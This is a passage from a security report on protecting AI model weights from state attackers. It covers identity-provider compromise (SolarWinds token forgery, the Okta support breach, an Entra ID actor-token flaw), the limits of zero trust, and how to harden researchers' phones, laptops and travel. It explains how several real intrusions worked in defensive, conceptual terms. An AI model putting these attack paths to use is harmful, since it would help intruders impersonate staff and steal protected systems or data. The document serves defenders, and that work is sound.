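### How single sign-on works

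With single sign-on, an employee logs in once and can then open every connected system. Suppose an engineer opens the code repository in the morning:

1. The repository sends the engineer's browser to the identity provider.
2. The provider checks the engineer's security key and looks up which groups the engineer belongs to.
3. The provider writes a token that names the engineer, the groups, the system it is for and the time it expires. It signs the token with its private key.
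4. The browser takes the token to the repository, which checks the signature with the provider's public key and lets the engineer in.

When the engineer opens the bug tracker an hour later, the provider issues another token without requiring the key again. Many companies use a token format called SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language).

Single sign-on is the right choice for an ordinary company, and RAND lists it at level 1. A company with 200 applications would otherwise have 200 sets of passwords, some held by small suppliers with poor security. Single sign-on lets the company require security keys for all 200 applications at once and shut out a departing employee by disabling one account.

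The drawback of relying on one identity provider is that an intruder who compromises it can impersonate any employee. With the provider's signing key, the intruder can forge a login token for anyone on staff. With an administrator's account, they can register a new login device for another employee or set the connected systems to trust a second provider. The US National Security Agency's advisory *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) describes intruders who stole signing keys and others who set up their own fake sign-on system.

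### Forged tokens in the SolarWinds campaign

Russia's SVR used the SolarWinds backdoor to enter its victims' networks, and in some of them it went on to reach the server that signed login tokens. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Campaign Focuses Attention on 'Golden SAML' Attack Vector* cites CISA's account that the intruders gained high-level access to the system that manages accounts, compromised the signing certificate and created their own tokens.

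A forged token bypasses even the best login method. Splunk's *A Golden SAML Journey* explains that the real login server takes no part in the sign-in, so the attacker never has to provide a second factor.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified that the intruders used this technique against about 15 percent of the campaign's victims, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Senator Ron Wyden's staff said one of these victims was the US Treasury, which lost emails from dozens of officials. Microsoft told Wyden that nobody had used the technique in a real attack before, but the NSA said attackers had used it since at least 2017. Microsoft acknowledged that its programs were not set up to detect the theft of the tools that grant cloud access.

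FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, confirmed at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021) that the company found the campaign because of an extra device registered for two-step login. The intruders had been in FireEye's network for several months by the time it found them, though they were active for only a few hours at a time.

A Microsoft engineer, Andrew Harris, had warned about the weakness before the attack. ProPublica reported that his stopgap required customers to turn off single sign-on, which few companies could do without disrupting their work.

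### A breach of Okta's support system

Okta provides single sign-on to more than 18,000 customers. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, by Okta's security chief (Bradbury, 2023), reports that an intruder had access to files in the company's customer support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023. Some of the files were recordings of browser traffic that customers had sent to help Okta diagnose faults, and these recordings contained session tokens. The intruder took files belonging to 134 customers and used the tokens to hijack the sessions of five.

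The intruder got in through a service account that could view support cases. An employee had saved the account's password to a personal Google account while using a work laptop, and Okta thinks the intruder probably got the password from that Google account or from the employee's personal device.

Customers noticed the intrusion before Okta did. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. Microsoft's investigators had made a similar wrong guess about Storm-0558 that June. Okta then missed the intruder's downloads for 14 days because opening a file from a different tab produced a different kind of log entry. It found them only after another customer, BeyondTrust, supplied an internet address that the intruder had used. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another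 Okta compromise* that Cloudflare detected the attack on its systems on 18 October. Okta identified Cloudflare as a target the next day.

In November, Okta found that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all users of its support system (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023). Customers in two environments built for US government work were not affected because they used a separate support system.

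Okta reported no theft of signing keys. The intruder obtained administrators' sessions through the support desk alone, so a developer that buys single sign-on also depends on how the vendor handles customers' files.

### A flaw in Entra ID

Entra ID is Microsoft's identity provider for organisations. In July 2025 a security researcher found a way to become an administrator of almost any organisation that used it. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the researcher's account, explains the two weaknesses involved.

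Microsoft's mail service used "actor tokens" to fetch data from other Microsoft services on a user's behalf. The actor token was signed, but the mail service put it inside a second, unsigned token that named the user. Whoever held one actor token could therefore name any user for the next 24 hours. An old interface to the directory also failed to check which customer's tenant the actor token came from. A researcher took an actor token from a test tenant, wrote a different tenant's identifier in the outer token, and gained access to that tenant.

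An attacker also needed the user's internal number. These numbers run in sequence, so a program could guess a valid one in minutes to hours. Actor tokens bypassed every security setting a customer could have used. Reading the directory left no trace in the victim's logs, and any changes appeared under a real administrator's name.

The researcher reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-55241*, rates its severity at 10, the maximum. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records, but customers can't check this themselves because reading data through the flaw wasn't logged. The researcher tried the attack only on test tenants.

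Microsoft's national clouds, separate versions for particular governments, have their own signing keys, so they were probably safe from an attack launched from the public cloud. The researcher could not test this without access to one. Storm-0558 had also relied on a service that accepted a valid signature from the wrong place, so Microsoft had missed this kind of check twice.

### Cases from 2026

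In January 2026, attackers exploited a similar flaw in the sign-on service of Fortinet, which makes firewalls. The flaw let anyone with a Fortinet cloud account and one registered device log in to other customers' devices. The Stack reported that the attackers used two accounts of their own to create administrator accounts on customers' systems.

The security company Avertium says the attacks had begun by 15 January. By 20 January, customers were reporting break-ins on firewalls with the latest updates. Fortinet blocked the two accounts on 22 January, and on 26 January it turned off the whole sign-on service for about a day. The feature is off by default, but SecurityWeek notes that registering a device through its control page turns it on unless the administrator opts out. A developer could have had this login path on the firewall around its weights without anyone deciding to enable it.

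In October hackers leaked records of more than 41,000 Department of Homeland Security employees and contractors, which they said came from an Okta sign-on service the department used (Starks, 2026, *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees*). Okta said it had no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems. The source is still unclear, but a staff directory like this helps a state decide whom to recruit or phish.

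### A separate provider for the enclosure

The Okta and Entra ID cases both support separation. Okta customers with a separate support system were out of reach, and Entra ID customers with separate signing keys probably were too. A developer can apply the same idea by giving the protected enclosure its own identity provider, which does not accept tokens from the company's main one.

The separation between the two identity providers is easy to undo by accident. If the second provider copies its user list from the main one, an intruder in the main provider can add a user to both. The intruder can also get into the second provider if the ordinary help desk can reset its accounts, or if its administrators use laptops that the main provider controls.

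Under RAND's caps on access to the weights, the second identity provider has few accounts to manage, even counting administrators. The drawbacks are that these people need a second login, the company needs staff to run and patch the system, and it might close only one of a person's two accounts when they leave.

It is harder to say whether an AI developer should build its own identity provider or use a vendor's cloud service. A home-made provider attracts less attention from attackers, but fewer people look for its mistakes, and login protocols are easy to get wrong. Microsoft missed an essential check twice despite its large security staff, and a small team at an AI developer is unlikely to do better from scratch. A vendor's service gets far more testing, but anyone can open an account and probe it, and one flaw may expose every customer.

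The best trade-off is probably an established product that the developer runs on its own machines, on a network unreachable from the internet. This does not guarantee security. The SolarWinds intruders stole signing keys from servers that the victims ran themselves, and the NSA reported in December 2020 that attackers were using a zero-day in VMware's identity products to forge tokens. If the enclosure has only a few systems, the developer may not need single sign-on there. Each system can check workstation certificates directly, and the key that signs new certificates can stay offline in a safe.

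### Protecting the signing key

A hardware security module keeps an intruder from copying the signing key, but it signs whatever the identity server sends it. It would not have stopped MagicWeb, malware from Midnight Blizzard, which was then called NOBELIUM. Microsoft reported that MagicWeb changed the claims about a user in an identity server's tokens and did not need the signing certificate.

Replacing the signing key regularly limits how long a stolen key is useful, as long as every system stops accepting the old one. The provider first publishes the new public key, then starts signing with the new private key, and withdraws the old public key once the last old tokens expire. If tokens last an hour, the two keys need to overlap for only a few hours. A mistake can lock everyone out, so the developer should automate the process and rehearse it.

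### A check that the provider cannot pass

The strongest protection is to require a second proof of identity that the provider cannot create. The gateway to the enclosure can keep its own list of employees' security keys and require a signature from one of them as well as the provider's token. Employees can use the same physical key for the provider and the gateway. An intruder with only a forged token could then reach the gateway but not get through it.

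The approval system needs this even more, because an intruder at the provider could otherwise propose a change as one employee and approve it as two others. The system should check approvers' signatures against a list of public keys stored inside the enclosure.

Login rules, access lists and approvals that all depend on one identity provider fail together, so they count as only one of RAND's four independent layers.

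Most of the work is in registration, because someone has to enrol each key in person and replace lost ones. If the gateway let anyone with a valid token enrol a new key, the second check would add almost no protection.

### Emergency accounts and alerts

A developer that suspects its identity provider has been compromised must be able to disconnect it, as Fortinet did. Local emergency accounts make this possible, but intruders often create extra local accounts to keep their access. The developer should keep a short list of permitted local accounts and treat any other local account as a break-in.

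Alerts on new trust relationships are the least expensive of these measures. A trust relationship is a setting that determines whose tokens a system accepts, and an intruder who adds one can sign tokens with their own key. Okta's *SAML Certificate Security* (2020) repeats NSA advice to look for unexpected additions. In an enclosure, such changes should be so rare that a person can investigate every alert. The alerts have to reach the security team by a route that the provider's administrators can't switch off.

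In November 2023, Cloudflare's security team got an automatic alert of this kind two minutes after an intruder added a service account to an administrators' group. The team disabled the account 35 minutes later, but by then the intruder had been reading internal documents for eight days without changing anything that set off an alarm.

### Assuming the provider is hostile

A developer can check its design by assuming that an intruder fully controls the main identity provider and working out what they could reach:

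1. List every system that accepts the provider's tokens. Include device management, the build service, backups, firewalls, door badges and the help desk.
2. For each system, write down what its most powerful user can do.
3. Follow each of those powers to the next system, for example from device management to an administrator's workstation and on to a weight server.
4. Mark every chain that ends at the weights, their key, the access lists or the approval system without passing a check that the provider cannot satisfy.

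Outside firms belong on the list if they administer any of these systems. In November, *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* (Jones, 2026) described an attacker who used valid credentials to reach the clients of companies that manage other firms' computers.

The security team can then run the test on a copy of the enclosure that holds random numbers in place of weights. Testers are given the ability to sign a token for any employee, including the chief executive and every administrator. They should be able to read that person's email, and perhaps much of the company's research, but not obtain the key to the weights, approve a change or enrol a new security key. The team should also switch off the identity provider to confirm that the enclosure keeps running and the emergency accounts work.

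## Zero trust and whether it holds against states

An identity provider confirms who an employee is, but many companies also grant access based on where the employee is connected. A firewall keeps outsiders out, but anyone on the office network can reach most internal systems, including an intruder who has taken over one office laptop. Zero trust removes the advantage of being on the office network by checking access requests wherever they come from.

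RAND's benchmark includes zero trust from level 1 to level 4, but lists it among the protections for the company's network and other assets, not among those for the weights themselves.

### One request to a weights service

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guide, defines zero trust as a set of ideas for deciding accurately on each access request, and granting the fewest rights needed, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Users are not trusted just because they are on the company's network, and permission to use one system does not carry over to another.

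Three components handle each request. The policy engine makes the decision, the policy administrator carries it out, and the enforcement point, usually a gateway in front of the protected system, opens or closes the connection. Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a model through a service that holds its weights:

1. Software on the researcher's workstation sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
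2. The engine looks up the researcher's identity, including their role and how they logged in.
3. It checks the workstation for missing updates, unapproved programs and known flaws.
4. It considers the context, such as the time, the location, the researcher's usual behaviour and reports of current attacks.
5. It compares all this with the rules for the fine-tuning service, then records its decision.
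6. If the answer is yes, the administrator gives the workstation and the gateway what they need to set up an encrypted connection. The service itself communicates only with the gateway.
7. If something changes, for example if a scan finds malware on the workstation, the administrator ends the connection.

The engine may not repeat every check for every action. The guide requires a decision for each session but allows the check to have happened only "sometime recently".

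Rose and colleagues compare the area behind a gateway to an airport terminal, where anyone past the security checkpoint can walk around freely. They recommend making this area as small as possible. If one gateway guards a whole data centre, an intruder who gets past it may meet no further checks.

### From Traditional to Optimal

CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) divides zero trust into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and data. Each pillar has four stages, which RAND assigns to its security levels: Traditional at level 1, Initial at level 2, Advanced at level 3 and Optimal at level 4. Traditional is the model's starting point, so level 1 requires very little. The table shows some of what Optimal adds to Advanced.

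| Pillar | Advanced (level 3) | Optimal (level 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Access for one session, based on need | Continual identity checks, and access only to the specific action and resource needed at that moment |
| Devices | A check when the device first connects | Checks throughout the device's life, with real-time analysis of risk |
| Networks | Small guarded zones around more of the systems | Small guarded zones everywhere, with connections that open only when needed |
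| Applications | Developers cannot put code into live systems themselves | Administrators cannot either; where feasible, every change requires deploying a new version |
| Data | Encryption in storage and in transit; leak prevention based on fixed labels | Encryption in use where appropriate; automatic blocking of suspected theft |

A developer that decrypts weights only inside a trusted execution environment, and runs only approved code there, already meets some of the Optimal stage's requirements for those machines. Extending zero trust to every laptop, account and application in the company is harder.

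At the Optimal stage of its maturity model, CISA wants organisations to make all applicable applications available to authorised users over open public networks, which conflicts with a protected enclosure. Such access suits a low-risk application like a holiday calendar much better than a service that can read the weights. A developer can exempt the weights, because CISA adds "where appropriate" and describes the maturity model as a guide rather than a strict set of requirements. That flexibility also means that two companies with quite different security could both claim to be at Optimal.

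CISA's model gives no count of organisations that have reached this stage, but the Pentagon has published figures for its own scale, which has 91 "target" activities and 61 more "advanced" ones. *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (Lopez, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's 58 components had completed 14 percent of the target-level activities as of February 2025. That June, GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that 4 of the 24 Pentagon business IT programmes it reviewed had no plan for reaching zero trust by the 2027 deadline. The Pentagon's scale is not equivalent to CISA's, but the figures suggest that even a large organisation with a strong reason to hurry needs years.

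### Google's redesign after 2009

Google built the best-known zero trust system in response to a state's attack. In January 2010, it announced that an attack from China had stolen some of its intellectual property (Ellis, 2019, *9 Years After*). The attack was part of Operation Aurora.

Traditionally, a device got access to services by being connected to a privileged network (Google, 2019). Google replaced this model with BeyondCorp, which bases access on the individual user and device. The company moved its internal applications onto the public internet, according to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page about the project. Employees can work from anywhere without a virtual private network (VPN), and an intruder does not get access to services just by reaching the office network.

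Google has used this approach for more than a decade, which is good evidence that a very large company can work this way but weaker evidence that it improves security. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) calls the internal adoption a success but gives no figures on intrusions. Google also introduced security keys and other defences over the same period, so outsiders can't tell how much of any improvement came from zero trust.

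Google's new design, Beyond Zero, approves or refuses individual actions instead of granting access to a whole application. It applies to AI agents as well as people, partly because attackers can use AI to take over powerful accounts faster. In a service that handles model weights, it could let a researcher run a test but refuse a request to export the results. Adkins and Ramamoorthy report that early versions have improved the detection of misused access, but do not say by how much.

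### What US military tests found

The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, sends red teams to attack military networks during exercises. Its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* covers 49 assessments in the 2022 fiscal year. DOT&E found that even partial zero trust could help military commands keep working through an attack, provided they had well-trained defenders. The office had not yet seen a complete implementation of zero trust.

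The red teams routinely got through networks' outer defences. But in at least two commands they could not break in or move around even after the testers gave them network access. This is encouraging because it tests what happens once an intruder is inside. However, DOT&E credited the result to staff who had hardened their headquarters networks, and did not attribute it to zero trust specifically. The following year, DOT&E reported improvements in well-defended parts of the network that had adopted some zero trust principles. Those parts had also been through several rounds of testing and repair, which may explain much of the improvement.

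The attackers in these tests were much weaker than a state. Exercises typically last one or two weeks, while RAND's standard state operation has about 100 people working for a year. DOT&E described a large gap between its red teams and advanced adversaries in time, tools and methods. The exercise rules also seldom allowed realistic damage.

The Navy tested zero trust more directly on Flank Speed, its Microsoft-based cloud service with more than 560,000 users. In spring 2024, after two months of preparation, a purple team spent a month on penetration tests and demonstrations. GovCIO Media's *DISA, Navy Progress in Zero Trust Implementation Goals* explains that purple teaming combines attackers and defenders. PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible for the service, reported that Flank Speed met all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones.

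The published results do not support a claim as strong as that of Randy Resnick, the Pentagon's zero trust chief, who said the result demonstrated that zero trust works "very effectively" against adversaries' latest attacks. They count the zero trust activities that Flank Speed met rather than the attacks it stopped, and Microsoft helped test a service built on its own products. A purple team can find faults quickly, but because the defenders know about the attack, the test cannot show whether they would have noticed a secret one.

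A customer's score also barely reflects flaws on the cloud provider's side. In 2022, the Pentagon's contracts did not let it independently test its cloud vendors' infrastructure. The Entra ID flaw found in 2025 bypassed every security setting available to customers, so a customer could have completed all 152 activities and still been exposed to it.

### Attacks that satisfy the policy

The policy engine can only judge the information it receives, and a state may control that information at several points.

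**Tokens.** The policy engine relies on the identity provider to confirm who is making a request. Storm-0558's forged tokens passed all of Microsoft's checks, and a policy engine would probably have accepted them too unless the context of the request looked unusual.

**Devices.** The engine often gets its information about a workstation from software running on it. Malware that controls the operating system can make that software falsely report that every update is installed. Advanced and Optimal organisations verify these reports, and attestation makes them harder to fake, though it covers only the software that the workstation loaded.

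Rose and colleagues warn that a compromised policy administrator could allow access that the rules forbid. An employee who can edit the policy engine's rules could do the same. An attacker could also steal the rules to learn which accounts can reach the weights.

A bribed researcher has a real account, an approved workstation and a plausible reason to use the weights service. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an insider, or an attacker with valid credentials, may still reach whatever the account is allowed to use.

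A zero-day in the gateway bypasses the policy altogether. The gateway has to accept messages from devices before checking whether to trust them, and a bug in how it handles those messages may let an attacker take control without logging in. Many gateways also depend on widely shared software. OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet connections, had 21 high-severity flaws reported in nine years, according to RAND. Attackers reportedly exploited Heartbleed, one of the best-known OpenSSL flaws, for months before it was disclosed in 2014.

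These figures describe ordinary internet software rather than zero trust gateways in particular, but the Fortinet sign-on flaw of January 2026 shows that security products have similar problems. In its discussion of level 5, RAND says off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles cannot currently defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state.

### What it still does after a break-in

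Supporters of zero trust can accept all of this, since the approach assumes that intruders will get in. Rose and colleagues argue that zero trust limits what intruders can do next. A stolen account without permission to use the weights service is still refused, however long the intruder stays on the network. An engine that compares requests with past behaviour is also more likely than a traditional network to detect a misused account.

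This should lengthen the breakout time, and each extra step gives the defenders another chance to notice the intruder. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance at each gateway, independently of the others. If the intruder starts on a receptionist's laptop and has to pass four gateways, the defenders' chance of noticing is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. If the intruder starts on the workstation of a researcher who already has access, they may have to pass only one gateway, and the chance is 20 percent.

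Zero trust therefore gives a state a reason to directly target the few people with access. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to concentrate on accounts with such access. If a developer adopts RAND's caps on access, it has fewer people to protect, but a patient attacker can also focus on those few.

The benefit also depends on having people who can act on the warnings. DOT&E's favourable findings repeatedly involve trained defenders, and an alert about an unusual request is of little use if nobody reads it until after the weights have been stolen.

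### Where the weights need physical isolation

Zero trust is most useful on the large company network around the enclosure, where thousands of employees need hundreds of systems and physical separation would be impractical. It doesn't solve several of the problems in protecting the weights themselves, which require other controls.

| Problem | What zero trust contributes | What else the weights need |
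|---|---|---|
| An intruder on an ordinary employee's laptop | Blocks systems the employee cannot use | A boundary that still holds if the policy software fails |
| An intruder on an authorised researcher's workstation | May notice unusual requests | Narrow interfaces and an output cap |
| A dishonest insider | Limits the insider to permitted actions | Approval by several people, and limits on copying |
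| A zero-day in the gateway or policy engine | Little at that gateway; other gateways may still hold | Physical separation, with simple hardware at each connection |
| Customers of the public service | Little, because the developer does not control their devices | Functions that return only answers |
| A thief inside the data centre | Almost nothing | Guards, and encryption while the weights are in use |

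Rose and colleagues mention the stricter option of denying all network access to a system and letting people use it only from a connected terminal. They consider this disproportionate in most cases because it could stop people from doing their work. Direct access to the weights is one of the exceptions, because at most 50 people need it under RAND's caps and a stolen copy cannot be recalled. The isolated room that RAND suggests for flexible research follows the same principle.

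Interfaces that have to stay connected can use both approaches. The developer can put a policy gateway in front of the enclosure to refuse most requests, and put the simple hardware behind the gateway to enforce the output cap regardless of what the gateway allows. The gateway's policy engine, like its list of security keys, has to be separate from the company's main identity provider. The gateway should also stay closed when the engine is unavailable, or an attacker could get past it by crashing the engine.

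## Protecting researchers' devices and travel

A state trying to steal model weights can start with the laptops and phones of the few people who have access to them. Attackers have already targeted AI companies' staff and the policy specialists around them, though there is no publicly known case of anyone obtaining a frontier model's weights this way.

### Who has targeted AI staff

In May 2024, a few OpenAI employees received emails from someone posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attachment, "some problems.zip", contained a shortcut file. Opening it would have displayed a list of ChatGPT error messages while installing SugarGh0st, malware that can record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy files. The email security company Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in its *Security Brief*, all apparently connected to one leading US AI organisation. OpenAI later confirmed in *SweetSpecter*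 (2024) that the group behind the emails had targeted its staff.

Evidence about who sent the emails is limited. Traces of Chinese in earlier SugarGh0st attacks suggested that the operators spoke Chinese, but Proofpoint could not link the campaign to a particular state's aims with high confidence. OpenAI relied on an unnamed "credible source" to identify a suspected China-based group. The company says that its filters kept the emails out of corporate inboxes and that the attempts failed. The group also wrote to employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters don't cover. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, found other SugarGh0st bait that would suit researchers, including a conference registration form and the abstract of a paper.

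In 2025, the security company iVerify reported unusual crashes on iPhones belonging to people at AI companies, political campaigns, media organisations and governments. It suspected that someone had attacked six of the phones through iMessage, but it had no malware sample. Apple disputed the claim and blamed an ordinary bug that it had already fixed.

Since at least April 2025, a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 has also phished staff at think tanks, universities, defence contractors and law firms. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee in February 2026 and as a former White House science official in July. The first email was a harmless invitation, for example to join an invented AI policy committee. Anyone who replied got a link to a relay page that captured their Microsoft session.

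Proofpoint linked TA419 to China because of its malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a Reuters story published by KSL. One target thought the email seemed slightly off and exposed the impostor by checking with others in the field. Neither account identifies any stolen material. The July campaign targeted fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint thought it showed an interest in US policymaking as well as in stealing technology.

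### Recruiters, false and real

Employees expect messages from strangers offering jobs, so posing as a recruiter is a convenient disguise for attackers. The accounts that OpenAI linked to the SugarGh0st group asked ChatGPT for variations on a job recruitment message. North Korean hackers have posed as recruiters for years and sent programmers coding tests that contain malware. An AI developer should forbid staff to run such tests on work machines.

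A false recruiter may also want information instead of access to a computer. On 3 June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint bulletin about China's use of professional networking sites, according to AEI's *China's LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026). South China Morning Post's *US and 'Five Eyes' allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat* (2026) reported that the agencies warned that Chinese spies were using such sites to recruit people with access to classified information. The following week, The Star's *FBI disables 13 Chinese suspected spying websites targeting US officials* (2026) reported that the FBI had disabled 13 suspected Chinese spying websites aimed at Americans with security clearances. Neither case was specifically about AI staff, but the same approach could work on them.

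In October 2026, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged them with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal trying to recruit them for a new AI venture. According to a court filing, the engineer had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The charge is unproven, and it is unclear whether the recorder captured anything useful. Whatever the outcome, a developer should treat executives' travel plans as sensitive and restrict who can search for them.

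### Breaking into a phone without a click

A phone processes some incoming messages before its owner sees them. In a zero-click attack, an attacker exploits a flaw in the software that does this to take over the phone without the owner touching anything.

In June 2023, the Russian security company Kaspersky reported such an attack on several dozen of its own employees' iPhones, which it named Operation Triangulation. The attack used four zero-days and worked roughly as follows:

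1. The attacker sent an invisible iMessage with a malicious attachment, which the phone opened automatically.
2. A flaw in how the phone handled fonts let the attachment run code.
3. A second flaw gave that code access to the phone's memory, and an undocumented hardware feature let it bypass the protection around the core of the operating system.
4. The code opened a hidden web page, which checked that this was the intended victim and then used another flaw to install the spyware.

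The spyware could record through the microphone, track the phone's location and copy stored passwords. It ran only in memory, so a restart removed it, but the attacker could reinfect the phone with another message. The oldest traces dated from 2019, so the campaign may have gone unnoticed for four years at Kaspersky, a company that specialises in finding malware. Kaspersky discovered it through unusual traffic on its office Wi-Fi. Russia's security service, the FSB, blamed the US National Security Agency and said Apple had helped. Apple denied helping, and Kaspersky did not name a culprit.

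### What current phone defences do

Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022, disables many of the features that zero-click attacks exploit. It blocks FaceTime calls from unknown contacts and most message attachments other than ordinary images, and it turns off some complex web technology. It would probably have blocked the attachment used in Triangulation.

There is some evidence that Lockdown Mode works. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied attacks with Pegasus, a commercial spyware product sold to governments. One of the attacks triggered warnings for some targets who used Lockdown Mode, and the researchers saw no sign that it had succeeded against the mode. Google found in 2026 that an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna stopped if it detected Lockdown Mode. Both findings concern attacks that somebody noticed, so they don't show how often a better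 attack gets through.

Android's Advanced Protection, which Google extended to phones in 2025, similarly trades convenience for security. It blocks apps from outside approved stores, restarts a phone that has been locked for three days and turns off 2G mobile connections, which are easy to intercept. It is newer than Lockdown Mode, and there is less public evidence that it has stopped attacks.

Recent phones also have hardware that makes memory flaws harder to exploit. The phone gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags, and a program must present the matching tag to use the block. A mismatch crashes the program. An attacker who has to guess one tag succeeds about 1 time in 16, or about 1 time in 256 if the attack requires guessing two. Each failure may leave a crash report for the security team.

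Google's Pixel 8 phones had a version of this in 2023, but it was off by default. In 2024, researchers showed that an attacker could sometimes learn the tags instead of guessing them. Apple designed the version in its iPhone 17, released in 2025, to resist that technique and keeps it on all the time. Apple reported that it tried to rebuild past real-world attacks to work against this protection and could not. This is encouraging, but Apple ran the test itself, and some attacks don't rely on memory flaws.

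A developer should give staff with sensitive access recent phones, turn these modes on and install updates immediately. The US National Security Agency also recommends restarting phones weekly, which is easy and would have temporarily removed the Triangulation spyware. Even with these measures, phones are not secure enough to be trusted devices, so no phone should be able to approve access to the weights.

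### Choosing a laptop

Ordinary laptops run thousands of programs and drivers, and a flaw in almost any of them may let an intruder in. RAND gives two examples of a safer system for level 4, Chromebooks and Qubes OS, which reduce this risk in different ways.

| | Chromebook | Qubes OS |
|---|---|---|
| Main idea | Run little besides a browser | Put each activity in its own virtual machine |
| If an employee opens a malicious file | The browser's isolation should contain it | The employee can open it in a disposable machine that disappears afterwards |
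| After a restart | The laptop checks the system's signature and rejects an altered copy | System files in most virtual machines return to a clean template, but personal files remain |
| Main weakness | Malicious browser extensions and stolen sessions | A flaw in the software that separates the machines |
| Best suited to | Staff who work through web tools | Specialists who need several tools or must examine untrusted files |

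The Chromebook is the better choice for most staff because it is easier to manage and leaves fewer settings to get wrong. The developer should block all extensions except a short approved list, and turn off the mode that lets users replace the operating system. Researchers lose little computing power, since the models run on servers. Qubes needs compatible hardware and more training, and top-tier administration would still require a dedicated workstation.

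Staff with sensitive access should keep personal accounts, apps and files off their work devices, and should do no work on personal ones. In 2022, an attacker broke into the home computer of an engineer at the password manager company LastPass through a flaw in media software. The attacker recorded the master password as the engineer typed it and used it to open a company vault containing keys to customer backups. Only four engineers had access to those keys, but one of them could reach the vault from a computer the company didn't control.

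RAND's level 4 also calls for automatic checks on devices. Because attestation covers only what the laptop loaded, the security team should also watch the laptop's network traffic from a separate machine, as Kaspersky did with its phones. If a check fails, the team should cut off the laptop's access, keep the laptop for examination and issue a clean replacement the same day. Staff will report odd behaviour sooner if they don't lose a week's work by doing so.

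### Phones in the office

The phone ban around the enclosure doesn't cover the offices where staff discuss security plans and training methods. A compromised phone can record those conversations without its owner knowing. A developer can hold sensitive meetings in a few rooms with lockers outside for phones, smartwatches and wireless headphones. Banning phones from the whole building would add little protection and annoy staff.

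Some employees need a phone connected to a medical device such as a glucose monitor. The security team should agree on exceptions for them privately in advance, and provide a landline so that families can reach employees in an emergency.

### Before a trip

Travel takes the device away from the guards and monitored networks that normally protect it. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises travellers to leave devices at home if they can do without them, and otherwise to take different ones from those they usually use. For staff with access to the weights or to systems that control them, the preparation could be:

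- The security team suspends all the traveller's sensitive rights, including the right to approve other people's requests.
- The traveller leaves their usual laptop, phone and security keys in a company safe.
- The team issues a loan laptop and phone that contain only what the trip requires, with a temporary email account.
- The traveller gets a number to call if an official takes a device or someone makes a suspicious approach.

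Suspending travelers' access rights is more reliable than blocking logins from foreign internet addresses, because an intruder can route a connection through a computer near the office. It also causes little disruption. If each of the 20 people who may copy the weights spends three weeks a year abroad, on average about one is away at a time. The developer needs to avoid sending everyone who can repair a system to the same conference.

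### At the border and in the hotel

Border officials in many countries can search travellers' devices. US officials searched about 47,000 devices in the 2024 fiscal year, roughly one for every 9,000 arriving travellers. Chinese rules that took effect in July 2024 set out how state security officers may inspect electronic devices. Searches of ordinary travellers are rare, but a state can target a researcher it is interested in.

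The traveller should switch the devices off before reaching the border, because a phone or laptop that nobody has unlocked since it started keeps more of its data encrypted. If officials demand a password, the traveller should not lie or try to hide anything. The loan device contains nothing that would justify resisting, and the traveller cannot give anyone access to the weights, even under pressure.

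US counterintelligence guidance warns that hotel rooms are often searched in some countries, and a room safe offers little protection from a state that can get the hotel's help. An intruder alone with a laptop can copy its disk or add a device that records keystrokes. Travellers should keep their devices close and treat any that have been out of sight as compromised. They should also use their own chargers, avoid hotel computers and not discuss anything sensitive in the room.

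### After the trip

On return, the devices go straight to the security team without joining the company's network, even its Wi-Fi. The team then:

1. asks about searches, lost devices and unusual contacts
2. copies the device for examination if there is any reason for suspicion
3. wipes it, or retires it after a high-risk trip, because malware in firmware can survive a wipe
4. closes the temporary account and ends its sessions from a clean computer
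5. restores the traveller's usual devices and rights

Some developers and governments have restricted travel itself. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. *The Information* reported that some employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. Such measures reduce foreign states' opportunities but limit employees' freedom, which loan devices and suspended access rights leave mostly intact.

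### The burden on staff with family abroad

An employee who visits parents in China every year will go through this procedure far more often than one whose family lives nearby, and colleagues may come to see that employee as a suspect. The developer could lose good people as a result. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had done their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States.

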